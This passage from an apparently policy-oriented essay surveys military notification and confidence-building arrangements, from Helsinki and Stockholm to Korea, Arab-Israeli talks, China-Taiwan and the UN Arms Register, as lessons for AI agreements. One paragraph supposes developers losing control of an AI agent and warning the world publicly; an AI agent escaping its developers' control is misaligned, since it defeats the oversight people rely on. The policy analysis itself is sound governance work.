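If the Act helped dissidents, it did so through its promises on human rights, so this history is not evidence about the effects of the notification clauses. It supports the narrower conclusion that signing a document with a regime, even one that includes military notification, need not strengthen the regime's hold on power. It also shows that negotiators can attach notification to demands that the other side dislikes. An agreement on notification alone, of the sort that governments now discuss for AI, would contain no such demands to offset any recognition it implied.

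### How well voluntary notice worked

NATO began giving notice promptly. In January 1976 a British minister, Roy Hattersley, told Parliament that Britain and its allies had so far notified seven exercises, some of them below the threshold, and had invited the other countries to observe one (Hansard, 1976). Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, writes in an article for the OSCE that states notified 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986 and let observers attend 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. They also notified 53 smaller exercises, of which observers saw 19.

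These totals leave out any exercise that a state should have notified but did not. The Los Angeles Times' 1986 report *Europe Security Pact Approved* called compliance "spotty to non-existent". Notice also did not prevent intimidation. Darilek describes how the Soviet Union staged large exercises near Poland's borders in 1981, when Polish reformers were threatening the pro-Soviet government. Critics of the early measures had warned that a state might use a notified exercise to prepare a surprise attack. They proposed inspection, which raised the objection about authority far more sharply than notice had.

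### From voluntary notice to inspection

Soviet leaders had long called inspection a cover for spying. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two powers photograph each other's territory from the air, Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the plan as espionage. The Soviet army had secrets that even simple notices might expose. Lundin retells a story from Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation at the talks on new measures that opened in Stockholm in 1984. Grinevsky tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff, that notification would help the Soviet Union by exposing NATO's aggressive policies. Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent Warsaw Pact exercise, on which five black arrows ran deep into West Germany. He explained that Soviet forces trained to attack first, with tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes along the frontier.

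Ogarkov was worried about what a rival would learn, and a disclaimer about recognition or authority would not have eased that worry. Lundin recalls that the military establishments of several countries resisted on-site inspection, and that Western commanders, too, later worried about foreign observers at their own exercises in West Germany.

The Soviet position changed because political leaders overruled the military. Lundin reports that in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government gave the military harsh instructions to accept the new measures, particularly inspection. Late that summer it sent Ogarkov's successor, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to Stockholm to announce the change. Grinevsky told reporters that Moscow would have to accept inspectors "until the quota has been used up," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*.

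The two sides then argued over the inspectors' aircraft. Moscow wanted the host country to supply and pilot the planes, while NATO feared that a host might provide defective ones and suggested using planes from neutral states, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. The East rejected neutral planes, and the final text left the two states concerned to agree on which aircraft to use. The conference stopped its clock on 19 September 1986 to meet a deadline and adopted the Stockholm Document on 22 September.

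| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Voluntary | Politically binding from 1 January 1987 |
| Exercises to notify | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if organised as a division or at least two brigades or regiments |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days, except for alerts sprung on the troops themselves |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European frontiers | As far as the Ural Mountains |
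| Observers | At the host's invitation | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Yearly declaration | None | Calendar of the next year's exercises, by 15 November |
| Limits on exercises | None | None above 40,000 troops unless in the calendar, or above 75,000 unless announced a year earlier still |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in any country, with no right of refusal |

Under the U.S. Department of State's text, a state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect a named area, giving its reasons. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons, but that could not delay the visit. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. Escorts from the host country accompanied them, and they could not enter certain restricted sites. Robert Barry,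 the chief American negotiator, told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that this was the first East-West accord in which the Soviet Union had agreed to inspection of military activities on its territory.

This was a real grant of authority, since each state gave up its right to refuse, but the negotiators kept it narrow. Any of the 35 states could inspect any other, though no more than once a year. The inspectors came from a single government and answered to no international agency. They sent their report to every participating state, but no body ruled on whether the host had complied, so the Soviet Union did not accept a supervising authority when it agreed to inspections.

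The system soon operated between the two German states as well. In August 1988, two years before unification, four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany. The West German government still did not regard East Germany as a foreign country, and the inspection did not require it to change that position.

### Reporting as a territorial claim

Under the Stockholm Document, the state on whose territory an exercise takes place must give notice of it, even if none of its own troops take part, and requests for inspection go to that state too. A government that gives notice of an exercise in a disputed region, or admits inspectors there, therefore acts as the region's sovereign. Richter notes that the Stockholm measures remain the core of the Vienna Document, which replaced them in 1990 and whose latest version dates from 2011.

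Georgia and Russia ran into this problem after their war of August 2008. Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states and kept troops in both, while nearly all other governments still regarded them as Georgian. If Russia considered its bases there to be in foreign states that had consented to them, it would see no basis for a Georgian request for information about them. Georgia would weaken its own claim to the regions by accepting a Russian report on those terms. Russia also refused to extend the mandate of the OSCE's mission in Georgia unless South Ossetia had a separate mission, and the last military monitors left in 2009.

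The sharpest dispute arose under a related agreement, the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty kept these flights at least ten kilometres from the border of any neighbouring state that was not a member, so neither Russia nor Georgia could apply the rule near Abkhazia and South Ossetia without taking a position on whether they were states. Russia treated them as states and applied the rule along its frontier with them. Georgia responded in 2012 by closing its territory to Russian observation flights, and the dispute prevented the treaty's regular flights altogether in 2018.

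In March 2014, before Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to invite military observers, and 30 states sent unarmed personnel. Armed men stopped them at the checkpoints into Crimea. Moscow complained that they had come without an invitation from the Crimean authorities, so the two sides were in effect arguing about who could invite observers to Crimea. Later that month the UN General Assembly called on states to avoid any dealing that might be interpreted as recognising a change in Crimea's status.

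After that, governments that rejected the annexation could still receive Russian figures under protest. Asking Moscow for permission to inspect its forces in Crimea was harder to reconcile with the Assembly's appeal, because the request would go to Russia as the territorial state. The United States took the same view of Russia's designation of an Open Skies airfield in Crimea. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called it an attempt to advance Russia's claim to the peninsula when he announced the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020.

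Under a rule that required each state to report its own forces, wherever they were, Russia could have reported its troops in Crimea without anyone conceding that Crimea was Russian. Inspections would still have raised the question of recognition, because whoever controls the territory must let the inspectors in.

The Vienna Document's other procedures failed for reasons that had little to do with territory. In February 2022 Ukraine used them to ask Russia to explain its troop build-up near the border. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia did not answer, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Disputes over Crimea had complicated the document's data exchange for nine years when Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, after a year of full-scale war. The document remains a political commitment among the other participants, but it no longer gives them regular information about the Russian army.

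## How do states that do not recognise each other give notice of military activity?

The two German states had settled how they would deal with each other by the time the Helsinki conference met. The two Koreas, Israel and most Arab states, and Beijing and Taipei have had reason to want warning of each other's exercises without having settled this. Their dealings are therefore a harder test than Helsinki of whether states can give notice before they recognise each other.

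### Korea

The armistice that halted the Korean War in 1953 is an agreement between military commanders. Its signatories were the American general who led the UN Command, the US-led force that had fought for South Korea, and the commanders of the North Korean army and the Chinese "volunteers". South Korea did not sign. Because the agreement was between commanders, the United States could deal with the North Korean army for decades without recognising a government in Pyongyang. The armistice created a commission of officers from both sides, which met at Panmunjom, between the two armies. The armistice does not require either side to announce exercises, but the UN Command came to use this channel to tell the North about its large exercises with South Korea.

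North Korea objected to the sender as well as to the exercises. In 1991 the UN Command appointed a South Korean general as its senior delegate. The North replied that South Korea had never signed the armistice, and stopped attending meetings. In 1994 it withdrew its delegation and replaced it with a "Panmunjom Mission" of its own army. Before the exercise of August 2012, the North Korean state news agency, KCNA (2012), mocked the "prior notice" that the Americans had sent through the "bogus" UN Command. The Panmunjom Mission then sent a formal protest to the American general who led both the UN Command and the combined US-South Korean forces. It addressed him as commander of the combined forces, the post that the North was willing to acknowledge.

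In March 2013 North Korea cut the telephone line at Panmunjom. That August, according to Daily NK, a Seoul news site that covers the North, the armistice commission's staff used a handheld microphone to announce the dates of the next exercise across the demarcation line. They could deliver the notice this way without the North's cooperation, but they could not get an acknowledgement or answer questions. The North had shown in 2012 that such notices reached it by quoting and ridiculing the UN Command's description of the exercise as "annual and defensive".

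The telephone came back into use in 2018, and North Korea has since used it to give a warning of its own. In October 2024 its army sent a message before it cut the roads and railways to the South and fortified the border, saying it wanted to prevent misjudgement and accidental conflict. The army described the recipient as the American military, and the UN Command confirmed that it had received the message.

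The two Koreas have twice tried to arrange notice directly. In December 1991 each still claimed to be the only lawful government of Korea, although both had joined the United Nations three months earlier. The preamble to their *Agreement on Reconciliation, Non-aggression and Exchanges and Cooperation* (1991), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, dealt with this by describing their relations as "not being a relationship between states" but "a special interim relationship" on the way to reunification. The text calls them "the South" and "the North". However, the two prime ministers signed with their full state titles, and a North Korean ambassador signed the covering letter on the database's copy.

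Article 12 of the reconciliation agreement between the two Koreas provided for a joint military commission to discuss and carry out various steps, including notice of major troop movements and exercises. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Koreas Sign Agreement on Reconciliation* summarised the accord as a promise that both sides would warn each other of troop movements and exercises, which is a stronger commitment than Article 12 contained. The commission never met. In late 1992 the North called off the first session in protest at plans to revive Team Spirit, a very large US-South Korean exercise.

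The North and South Korean defence ministers tried again in Pyongyang on 19 September 2018. Their military agreement mostly banned activity near the border instead of requiring notice of it. From November, neither army could fire artillery or hold regimental field exercises within five kilometres of the demarcation line, and aircraft had to stay out of a wider strip. The agreement required notice for exceptions, so a helicopter could fight a fire or evacuate a patient inside the strip if its operators told the other side first. The ministers left large exercises to a joint military committee, which the two governments never convened.

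Recognition had little to do with the collapse of this agreement. After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, South Korea suspended the flight restrictions, and a day later the North announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the agreement. South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024, after the North sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish over the border. President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement step by step, but the North has rebuffed him.

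Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, abandoned the idea behind the 1991 preamble in December 2023, when he described the two Koreas as two states hostile to each other. In October 2024 state media reported that the South was now a hostile state under the North's constitution. In principle this should make notice easier, because a government that regards its neighbour as a foreign state can write to it as one. But the North had stopped answering the inter-Korean telephone lines in April 2023, and Kim used the new doctrine to rule out talks. The doctrine also left Seoul with the recognition problem. South Korea claims the whole peninsula in its constitution, so a South Korean minister who wrote to Pyongyang as a foreign capital would seem to accept Kim's view that the Koreas are two states.

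In 2026 the United States and South Korea publicised their military exercises. U.S. Forces Korea (2026) announced the spring exercise, Freedom Shield, on 25 February, twelve days before it began. Officers from Sweden and Switzerland, the remaining active members of a neutral commission that the armistice created, were to observe it, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Donald (2026), in *Freedom Shield 26*, called the exercise "annual, transparent" and consistent with the armistice. Donald speaks for the UN Command, the combined command and the American forces in Korea. A photograph in The Citizen's *North Korea denounces upcoming US-South Korea drills, vows stronger nuclear deterrence* (2026) shows him beside a South Korean officer at an August press briefing on the summer exercise. North Korea could learn of the exercises from the news even if no one at Panmunjom answered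 the telephone.

North Korea still objected to the exercises. The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Protests South Korea-U.S. UFS Exercise* quotes the North's foreign ministry calling the August exercise an "invasion war exercise by hostile countries". In 2012 the response came from the North Korean army's mission at Panmunjom, which used the language of the armistice. A foreign ministry complaint about hostile countries fits the North's two-state doctrine, but two statements fourteen years apart are weak evidence that its practice has changed.

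### Israel and the Arab states

In January 1992 the American secretary of state, James Baker, proposed that Israel and its neighbours begin with modest measures, including "notifications of selected military-related activities" (quoted in Landau 2017), to reduce the risk of incidents and miscalculation. The Arms Control and Regional Security working group (ACRS), one of five groups that grew out of the Madrid peace conference, took up the idea. It met from 1992 to 1995 and included Israel, thirteen Arab states and a Palestinian delegation. When it started, Egypt was the only Arab state with diplomatic relations with Israel.

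At the first working meeting, in May 1992, the Arab delegations jointly proposed advance warning of exercises, a register of arms imports, published military budgets and visits to defence installations, according to the Wilson Center's timeline of the talks. They did not treat notice itself as a concession. The Arab governments that objected did so because they would be dealing with Israel. They feared "normalisation", meaning the ordinary dealings of states at peace, which they had withheld from Israel pending a settlement with the Palestinians and Syria. Normalisation covers more than legal recognition, since a government can recognise a state and still refuse to trade or hold routine meetings with it.

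Syria and Lebanon refused to attend any of the five groups. *An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group* (Notte and Kane, 2022) draws on interviews with forty former delegates. One said that the two governments equated the talks with "normalization of Israel" while Israel still occupied their land. A Palestinian delegate thought the talks had rewarded Israel before the conflict was resolved. The delegates were recalling events from thirty years earlier, and their accounts can't be checked against official records because the participants had agreed to keep none.

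Routine contact had some of the political effect that the objectors expected, although no Arab government recognised Israel in law by sending an official to a workshop in Antalya. *The Middle East Arms Control and Regional Security Talks* (Jentleson, 1996) listed among the early achievements the beginning of a shift among Arab states towards "tacit acceptance of Israel's permanence as a state". Jentleson, who had served on the American delegation, was praising the same effect that Syria stayed away to avoid.

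The organisers made the contact less formal. They called ACRS a working group and ran it at first as a seminar on Cold War experience, with no national negotiating positions. Ministers did not attend, and several Gulf and North African states sent staff from their local embassies. A draft statement of the group's aims, which UNIDIR (2020) reproduces, refers to "Regional participants" rather than states. This wording could include the Palestinians, who sat within Jordan's delegation until 1993 and then had their own. Saudi Arabia at first agreed to attend only as part of a joint Gulf delegation.

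Outsiders did much of the work. Turkey ran the workshops on giving notice and drafted the text. The Dutch arranged a communications network through a hub in The Hague, so that messages between, say, Israel and Oman could travel through equipment that European states already used for the same purpose. Naval officers from ten delegations, including Israel's, met in Canada in 1994. Jentleson cites a Canadian official who observed that the officers differed more by geography than along Arab-Israeli lines.

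At a full meeting in Tunis in December 1994, the delegates agreed to give notice of exercises involving more than 4,000 troops or 110 tanks, according to the Wilson Center. Both figures are roughly a third of those in the Stockholm Document. The agreement could not take effect until every participant, including those absent from Tunis, confirmed its acceptance. In 1995 the experts decided that notice could begin within a month of the next full meeting, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group*. That meeting never took place, and the U.S. Department of State's *Middle East Peace Process Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) Working Group* (2001) confirms that the parties did not carry out the measures they had agreed. The network opened in March 1995 but carried few messages, because no measure required regular reports.

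How far fear of normalisation caused the breakdown is a matter of judgement. Saudi Arabia objected most clearly in May 1994, when it called a proposed declaration of principles a pretext for normalisation that had "nothing to do with arms limitation". Other Arab delegations agreed that such a declaration was premature before a comprehensive peace. They were objecting to the declaration, not to the text on notice, which went ahead. Delegates downgraded the declaration to a "statement" but still failed to adopt it. Jentleson attributes the Saudi position partly to Syrian pressure, rivalry with Qatar and worry about Islamist opposition at home. He blames the breakdown mainly on Egypt, which refused to let anything proceed until Israel dealt with its nuclear weapons.

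The fear did weaken the scheme indirectly, by keeping Syria out. Israel hesitated to give military information to other Arab states because it had to assume that Syria would see the information and send none back. The same sensitivity made the process fragile. A search-and-rescue demonstration planned for waters off Port Said moved to Italy after Saudi Arabia opposed it, and few regional parties came. Several Arab states pulled out of a later joint naval activity, partly because an Israeli newspaper had reported on it.

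Neutral labels also did not settle who could take part. The Palestinians had sat with Israel as a "regional party" for more than two years when, in December 1995, an Egyptian diplomat told the Americans that Israel wanted to exclude them from a smaller round of talks on the grounds that they were not a state.

### China and Taiwan

Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and describes its exercises around the island as an internal matter. On that view, it owes Taipei no notice of the kind that one state gives another, and sending it would treat the authorities there as a separate government. But in 2004, and again in a speech by President Hu Jintao at the end of 2008, Beijing offered to discuss a mechanism for military trust if Taipei accepted that both sides belong to one China.

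By accepting Beijing's condition, Taipei would concede the main point in dispute in return for a warning. President Chen Shui-bian called in 2004 for a code of conduct in the strait without accepting the condition. Taiwan's governments since 2016 have also declined to endorse Beijing's formula, and Beijing suspended official contacts that year. The risk for Taipei lies in the political terms that Beijing attaches to an answer. The request itself would carry little risk, since almost every other government already deals with Beijing.

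Taipei mostly receives public notice. Chinese authorities publish warnings to shipping and notices to air missions, the standard alerts that tell pilots about temporary hazards, and Taiwanese officials read them as everyone else does. These notices name no recipient, so Beijing can issue them without addressing Taipei in any capacity.

China's notices of military activity near Taiwan have not been reliable. In February 2025, Focus Taiwan reported that Taiwan's defence ministry had condemned China for setting up a zone for "shooting exercises" near the island without prior notice. During the large exercise of December 2025, the Chinese military command responsible for the area published a map of the drill zones on 29 December, after the operation had begun. DW counted five large zones in the military's announcement, while Michigan Public (2025) reported that, according to Taiwan's aviation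 authority, a Chinese notice listed seven temporary danger zones for rocket firing from 8 a.m. the next day. The firing came with perhaps a day's warning and the exercise as a whole with almost none, compared with 42 days under the Stockholm Document.

China has also issued airspace warnings without announcing an exercise. In December 2024 it reserved seven airspace zones, which Taipei Times (2024) described as preparation for drills that Taiwan expected, but Beijing never announced any. In the spring of 2026 it reserved airspace over the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea, hundreds of kilometres north of Taiwan, for 40 days. Taipei Times (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, called this unusual because exercises normally last a few days. An aviation notice specifies where and when pilots should not fly, but it need not give the purpose of the activity or the size of the force, which the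 other side's military needs to know to judge whether an attack is coming.

The notices can also add to the threat. The Korea Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air, sea control nearby* (2026) describes an August 2026 report in which Taiwan's defence ministry wrote that China's recent exercises around the island have all centred on "joint blockade/control" of its sea lanes. A warning that keeps merchant ships and airliners away from Taiwan's ports has part of the effect of a blockade for a day or two. Taiwan also manages air traffic in the region around the island, so by closing airspace there, China claims a power that Taipei considers its own. Taipei can therefore reasonably object to sweeping warnings as well as to a lack of warning.

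Civil aviation has produced the best result. In April 2023 Beijing told Taipei that it would close airspace north of Taiwan for three days. Taiwan protested, and China cut the closure to 27 minutes on one morning. It turned out to be for a satellite launch. Neither side had to change its position on Taiwan's status. The three-day closure would have disrupted flights across the region, which probably gave Beijing more reason to compromise than a purely military complaint would have.

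### What the devices remove and what they cost

| Device | Example | Objection it removes | Cost in reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party channel | The UN Command; the Dutch communications hub | Neither rival has to address the other | The recipient may reject the messenger, and two-way questions are slow |
| Military-to-military contact | The telephone at Panmunjom; the inter-Korean military lines | No embassy or foreign ministry takes part | Either army can stop answering, as the North did in 2013 and 2023 |
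| Parties described by role instead of title | "Commander"; "the South and the North"; "regional participants" | No one has to use a title that implies statehood | The dispute returns when someone must decide who may fill the role |
| Public notices to all shipping and aircraft | Chinese notices around Taiwan | The sender names no recipient and admits no right to notice | No acknowledgement or explanation, and often little lead time |
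| Disclaimer | The 1991 inter-Korean preamble | Signing or receiving a notice becomes poor evidence of legal recognition | It delivers no information, and one side can later renounce the idea behind it |

A disclaimer has legal effect, as the German cases showed, while the other devices mostly change how the contact looks. None of them addresses Syria's objection to dealing with Israel at all before a settlement. They also do little to help with Beijing's demand for agreement on one China, because Beijing made that a condition for talks rather than a matter of wording.

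Methods of giving notice that require less acknowledgement between rivals also give them less opportunity to ask about a notice they do not understand. When China closes airspace, it concedes almost nothing to Taipei, but Taipei has to guess what the closure means. A telephone line between two armies allows questions, but answering is a small acknowledgement, and a hostile government withholds that first. The practical remedy is to use several methods at once. In Korea, the allies can brief the press, invite neutral observers and send word through Panmunjom, and the North then has to ignore all three to claim surprise.

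Public notice would suit reports of lost control over an AI agent better than reports of training runs. A government whose developers had lost control of an agent could warn network operators everywhere, much as it warns ships of a missile test, and its rival could read the same notice. A training run does not require closing airspace, as a missile test can, so it gives a government no similar reason to issue a public warning.

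## When have states refused to report because a report would confer status?

In November 1998 China stopped reporting its arms trade to the United Nations because the United States had named Taiwan as a customer in its own report. This is the clearest case of a government ending an exchange of information because it might confer status on someone else. For related reasons, North Korea has objected to giving notice of missile launches, and China has objected to holding nuclear talks with India. Both governments also had other reasons to withhold information, so their later actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements.

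### China and the UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asked every member to volunteer yearly figures on its exports and imports of seven kinds of heavy weapon, including tanks, warships and missiles. The Secretary-General publishes the reports so that governments can spot a dangerous build-up early. China took part at first, but from 1996 the United States included its deliveries to Taiwan, and China protested each time. Deen (1998) lists the American entries for 1997 in *United Nations*, a dispatch for the news agency IPS: 30 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles and launchers. China withdrew in the week that the UN released these figures, and vowed to stay out until the United States left Taiwan off its list.

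Li Changhe, speaking for China, argued in the Assembly's disarmament committee that the Register should record only transfers between sovereign states, and that Taiwan, as a province of China, should not appear in it. He said that the listing violated China's sovereignty and interfered in its internal affairs, and that the Register had become "politicised".

The listing conceded nothing in law. Ker-Lindsay's test looks for an intention to recognise, and Washington showed no intention of reversing its 1979 decision to recognise the People's Republic instead of the government in Taipei, which Kan (2007) recounts in *Taiwan*, a report for Congress. According to the Arms Control Association's *Global Arms Exports Continued Upswing in 2005*, Chinese officials contended that the American reports raised Taiwan's international stature, a looser concern than legal recognition. The UN's form gave them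 some grounds, because the version that the United States filled in for 2007 has a column headed "Final Importer State(s)", where a delivery to Taiwan would have had to be entered.

Taiwan had reported nothing, and SIPRI's *International arms transfers* notes that the UN does not ask it to. China's own reports never had to mention the island. But China could not change what the United States reported, and two years of protest had achieved nothing. If China had stayed in the register, it would have published its figures every year beside a list that placed Taiwan among importing states, and other governments might eventually have taken its silence for consent. Withdrawal gave China some leverage, because a register of the world's arms trade is much less useful without one of the main suppliers.

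SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, suspected that this was a pretext, writing that China had used the American reports "as a justification for not reporting". There is some support for this view, since China was always reluctant to report in detail. The Acronym Institute listed China, Russia and India as the main obstacles to getting every state to name the types of weapon it traded. At a 2006 review of the Register, most experts wanted it to cover smaller warships than the group finally agreed on, but the Chinese expert objected. Even after China resumed reporting, its report for 2007 showed no exports to Jordan, which said it had received 1,650 Chinese mortars that year.

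Still, China's objection was probably sincere, since it returned once the listing stopped. Reporting is voluntary, so a government that only wanted secrecy could have stayed away or found a new grievance. China's complaint was also narrow enough to be resolved by removing an entry, unlike that of most Arab governments, which have boycotted the Register for decades because it leaves out Israel's nuclear weapons. China also kept sending experts to the Register's reviews during its boycott. But it gave up little by not reporting, since it disliked publishing the details anyway.

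### What the settlement cost

Diplomats ended the dispute with a rule that does not name Taiwan. In July 2006 experts from 20 governments, including China and the United States, recommended that states report only transfers between UN members (United Nations, 2006). The UN General Assembly's *Transparency in armaments* (2006) endorsed the change that December. The United States could accept a general rule about membership without agreeing that Taiwan was a Chinese province. It also planned to publish its deliveries to Taiwan separately. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Register of Conventional Arms 2007* has no entry for Taiwan, but a note below the table refers readers to a State Department web page for more information on American transfers.

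Beijing presented the settlement as an American correction, despite the neutral rule. In *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China would report again because "the country concerned" had stopped its behaviour. By 2011 the ministry was calling the American listing an "erroneous practice" and the problem "satisfactorily resolved". East Germany had likewise presented its signature as a success despite a disclaimer in 1963.

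China's boycott hid only some of its arms transfers, because the other country in a transfer could still report it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Global Arms Exports Climbed in 2004*, other countries reported sending China 775 weapons that year, all but one of them from Russia. Bangladesh, Gabon and Pakistan reported receiving 134 weapons from China. Any Chinese sales to countries that did not report, including many African states, stayed hidden. The association's *Global Arms Exports Soar in 2007* says that China's first two reports after its return declared 387 exports for 2006 and 120 for 2007, and that five of its nine customers in 2007 were African.

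In return, the Register lost its entries for Taiwan, which were sometimes large. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reports 1998 Arms Transfers to UN* records that Taiwan was the biggest recipient of American weapons in 1998, with 355 of the 2,700 that Washington declared. The Register now shows what China buys but not what Taiwan buys, even though an arms race across the strait is the sort of thing it exists to reveal. The exchange was still worthwhile, because the American figures remained available elsewhere and only China could supply its own. It would have been less so if Taiwan's supplier had been a secretive government, or if Taiwan had been the only source of the information.

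Disputes over status do not explain the Register's later decline. Wezeman and Wezeman, in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, count more than 110 reports a year in the early 2000s, 41 in 2021 and 70 in 2023. The United States missed its 2022 report because of staffing problems. In January 2026, a presidential memorandum (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026) ordered an American withdrawal from dozens of bodies, and The Independent reported that the Register was among them. The White House said that these bodies promoted, among other things, "global governance" in conflict with American sovereignty. This objection to outside authority fits the Register poorly, since it collects voluntary forms and has no inspectors.

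### Notice of launches that the Security Council forbids

The UN Security Council has banned North Korea's ballistic missile launches since 2006, and in 2009 it extended the ban to any launch using ballistic missile technology, including satellite rockets. Ships and aircraft still need to know where the debris will fall. According to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, a treaty on safety at sea that North Korea has signed requires warning of missile firings, space missions and naval exercises. Radio services broadcast these warnings to all ships in a sea area, and Japan coordinates them for the area around Korea. North Korea therefore sends its launch notices to the Japanese coast guard, although the two governments have no diplomatic relations.

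Asking North Korea to warn others before a launch can sound like permission to launch as long as it gives warning, and a government that complains about a missing warning seems to treat the failure to warn, rather than the launch, as the offence. North Korea can also cite its notices as proof of good conduct. It has most to gain from this with satellite launches, because it claims the same right to use space as any other country, and ordinary space powers send notices.

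Still, the request does not make the launch legitimate. The duty to warn protects the crews of passing ships, who are in the same danger whether or not the launch is lawful. Similarly, a driver who hits someone while speeding has to stop and report the accident, but that duty does not give the driver permission to speed. The International Court of Justice made its exception for the people of Namibia on similar grounds. A shipping agency also has no power to lift a Security Council ban.

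Governments have also continued to condemn launches after receiving notice of them. DiCarlo (2023), in *Remarks to the Security Council on Non-Proliferation/DPRK*, reported that North Korea notified the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, one day before it launched a spy satellite on 31 May 2023. The United States and Japan still called for an emergency meeting of the Security Council. The meeting produced no statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Council Fails to Condemn North Korean Launch*. The notice is unlikely to be the reason, because China and Russia had been blocking new measures since 2022.

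The argument is weaker when a government asks for warning and never mentions the ban. The IMO's members addressed this problem in a resolution that same spring. Thirteen states had asked for action in March, and on 31 May a majority of the more than 100 countries at the IMO's safety committee voted for the resolution, as Reuters' *North Korean Missile Tests Pose Threat to Shipping, IMO Warned* (2023) reported. The published text, IMO's *Strengthening Measures for Ensuring the Safety of International Shipping* (2023), is dated 8 June. It condemns North Korea for launching missiles without proper notice, "aside from" their conflict with the Security Council's resolutions, and calls on North Korea to send warnings and to cease "unlawful and unannounced" launches across shipping lanes.

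The clause beginning "aside from" works as a disclaimer, letting the committee ask for notice while recording that the launches are illegal. The demand to cease is worded less carefully, because a North Korean lawyer could read "unlawful and unannounced" to mean that an announced launch is acceptable. The council of ICAO (2023), the UN's aviation agency, made that reading harder by complaining separately about the danger to aircraft and about the North's disregard for the Security Council.

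### Pyongyang's reply

Shipping Position reported that North Korea had already told the IMO committee it was "not in a position" to give notice of its military exercises and "self-defensive measures", which it described as routine acts of a sovereign state. North Korea added that it took shipping routes into account when choosing where its missiles would land. On the face of it, North Korea was denying that an outside body has any authority over a state's defence. It also had a military reason to refuse, since a warning would give American and Japanese forces time to position ships and aircraft to track the missile.

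The resolution condemning launches without notice came on the day of a launch for which the IMO had received notice, and Pyongyang exploited this. A commentary in its state media said that advance notice was "no longer necessary" (The Japan Times, 2023) and that in future the IMO should "know and take measures by itself" (DW). A spokesman complained of the agency's "fickle attitude". He also said the IMO had told the North that it need not inform the agency, because warnings go directly to ships (The Korea Times, 2023). Other statements called the agency an American plaything, much as Li had called the Register politicised.

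The spokesman was partly right. Shin (2023) writes in *IMO may adopt resolution again if North Korea launches satellite without notice* that IMO membership obliges North Korea to give warning. But the resolution asks for a warning through the radio service, which runs through Japan, so North Korea could stop writing to the IMO's headquarters in London and still do most of what the rules required.

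That is roughly what happened. Before each of its next three satellite launches, in August and November 2023 and in May 2024, North Korea gave the Japanese coast guard a launch period and a set of danger zones. It did not always keep to them, and in November it launched more than an hour before the period began. It went on testing ballistic missiles without any warning. A government that found notice humiliating would have stopped sending it to Japan, of all countries. North Korea kept up the notices that support its claim to be an ordinary space power and withheld the ones that would help its enemies watch its missiles. Its threat to end all notice looks tactical, a way to punish the IMO for a vote. (The Korea Times' *IMO adopts first-ever resolution condemning N. Korea's missile launches* (2023) notes that the resolution was not legally binding, so it had few other consequences to resent.)

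### India, China and the rank of nuclear-weapon state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China meets that definition, but India, which first tested a device in 1974, does not. India tested again in 1998 and has never joined the treaty. In *Engagement without Recognition: A Pathway to China-India Risk Reduction Dialogue?*, Chiara Cervasio and Rishi Paul of BASIC, a British think tank, write that China has shown no interest in sustained talks with India on nuclear weapons and cites both the treaty's definition and the risk of legitimising India's nuclear status. The two countries have fought deadly skirmishes on their border but have no official forum for reducing nuclear risks.

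The legal part of China's objection is weak. The NPT's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states is fixed, so no talks between Beijing and New Delhi could make India one under the treaty. In June 1998, China voted for Security Council Resolution 1172, which recalled that neither India nor Pakistan could have that status.

China's worry makes more sense as one about rank. It is one of only five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and nuclear talks between equals would help India in its long effort to present itself as China's peer. The stronger side also loses less by refusing, which gives Beijing a tactical reason to maintain its objection. China is willing to exchange notices with India on other military matters. In 1996 the two governments agreed to warn each other of exercises by more than about 5,000 troops near their disputed border, and under a 1993 agreement, references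 to the line between their armies do not prejudice either side's claims. If China could accept a disclaimer for territory it claims as its own, a disclaimer could presumably also protect its position on India's nuclear status.

Cervasio and Paul propose almost exactly that. They borrow the idea of engagement without recognition from the study of breakaway territories and suggest that officials begin with small, low-level talks, which might lead to an agreement on dangerous nuclear incidents at sea. China would make clear throughout that it still did not recognise India's nuclear status, and both sides would agree not to treat the talks as recognition. They also warn that China must not treat India disrespectfully or as an inferior. These two conditions are hard to meet together, because an Indian diplomat who hears at every meeting that his country is not a proper nuclear power may well feel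 insulted. One statement at the outset would probably work better than repeating it each time.

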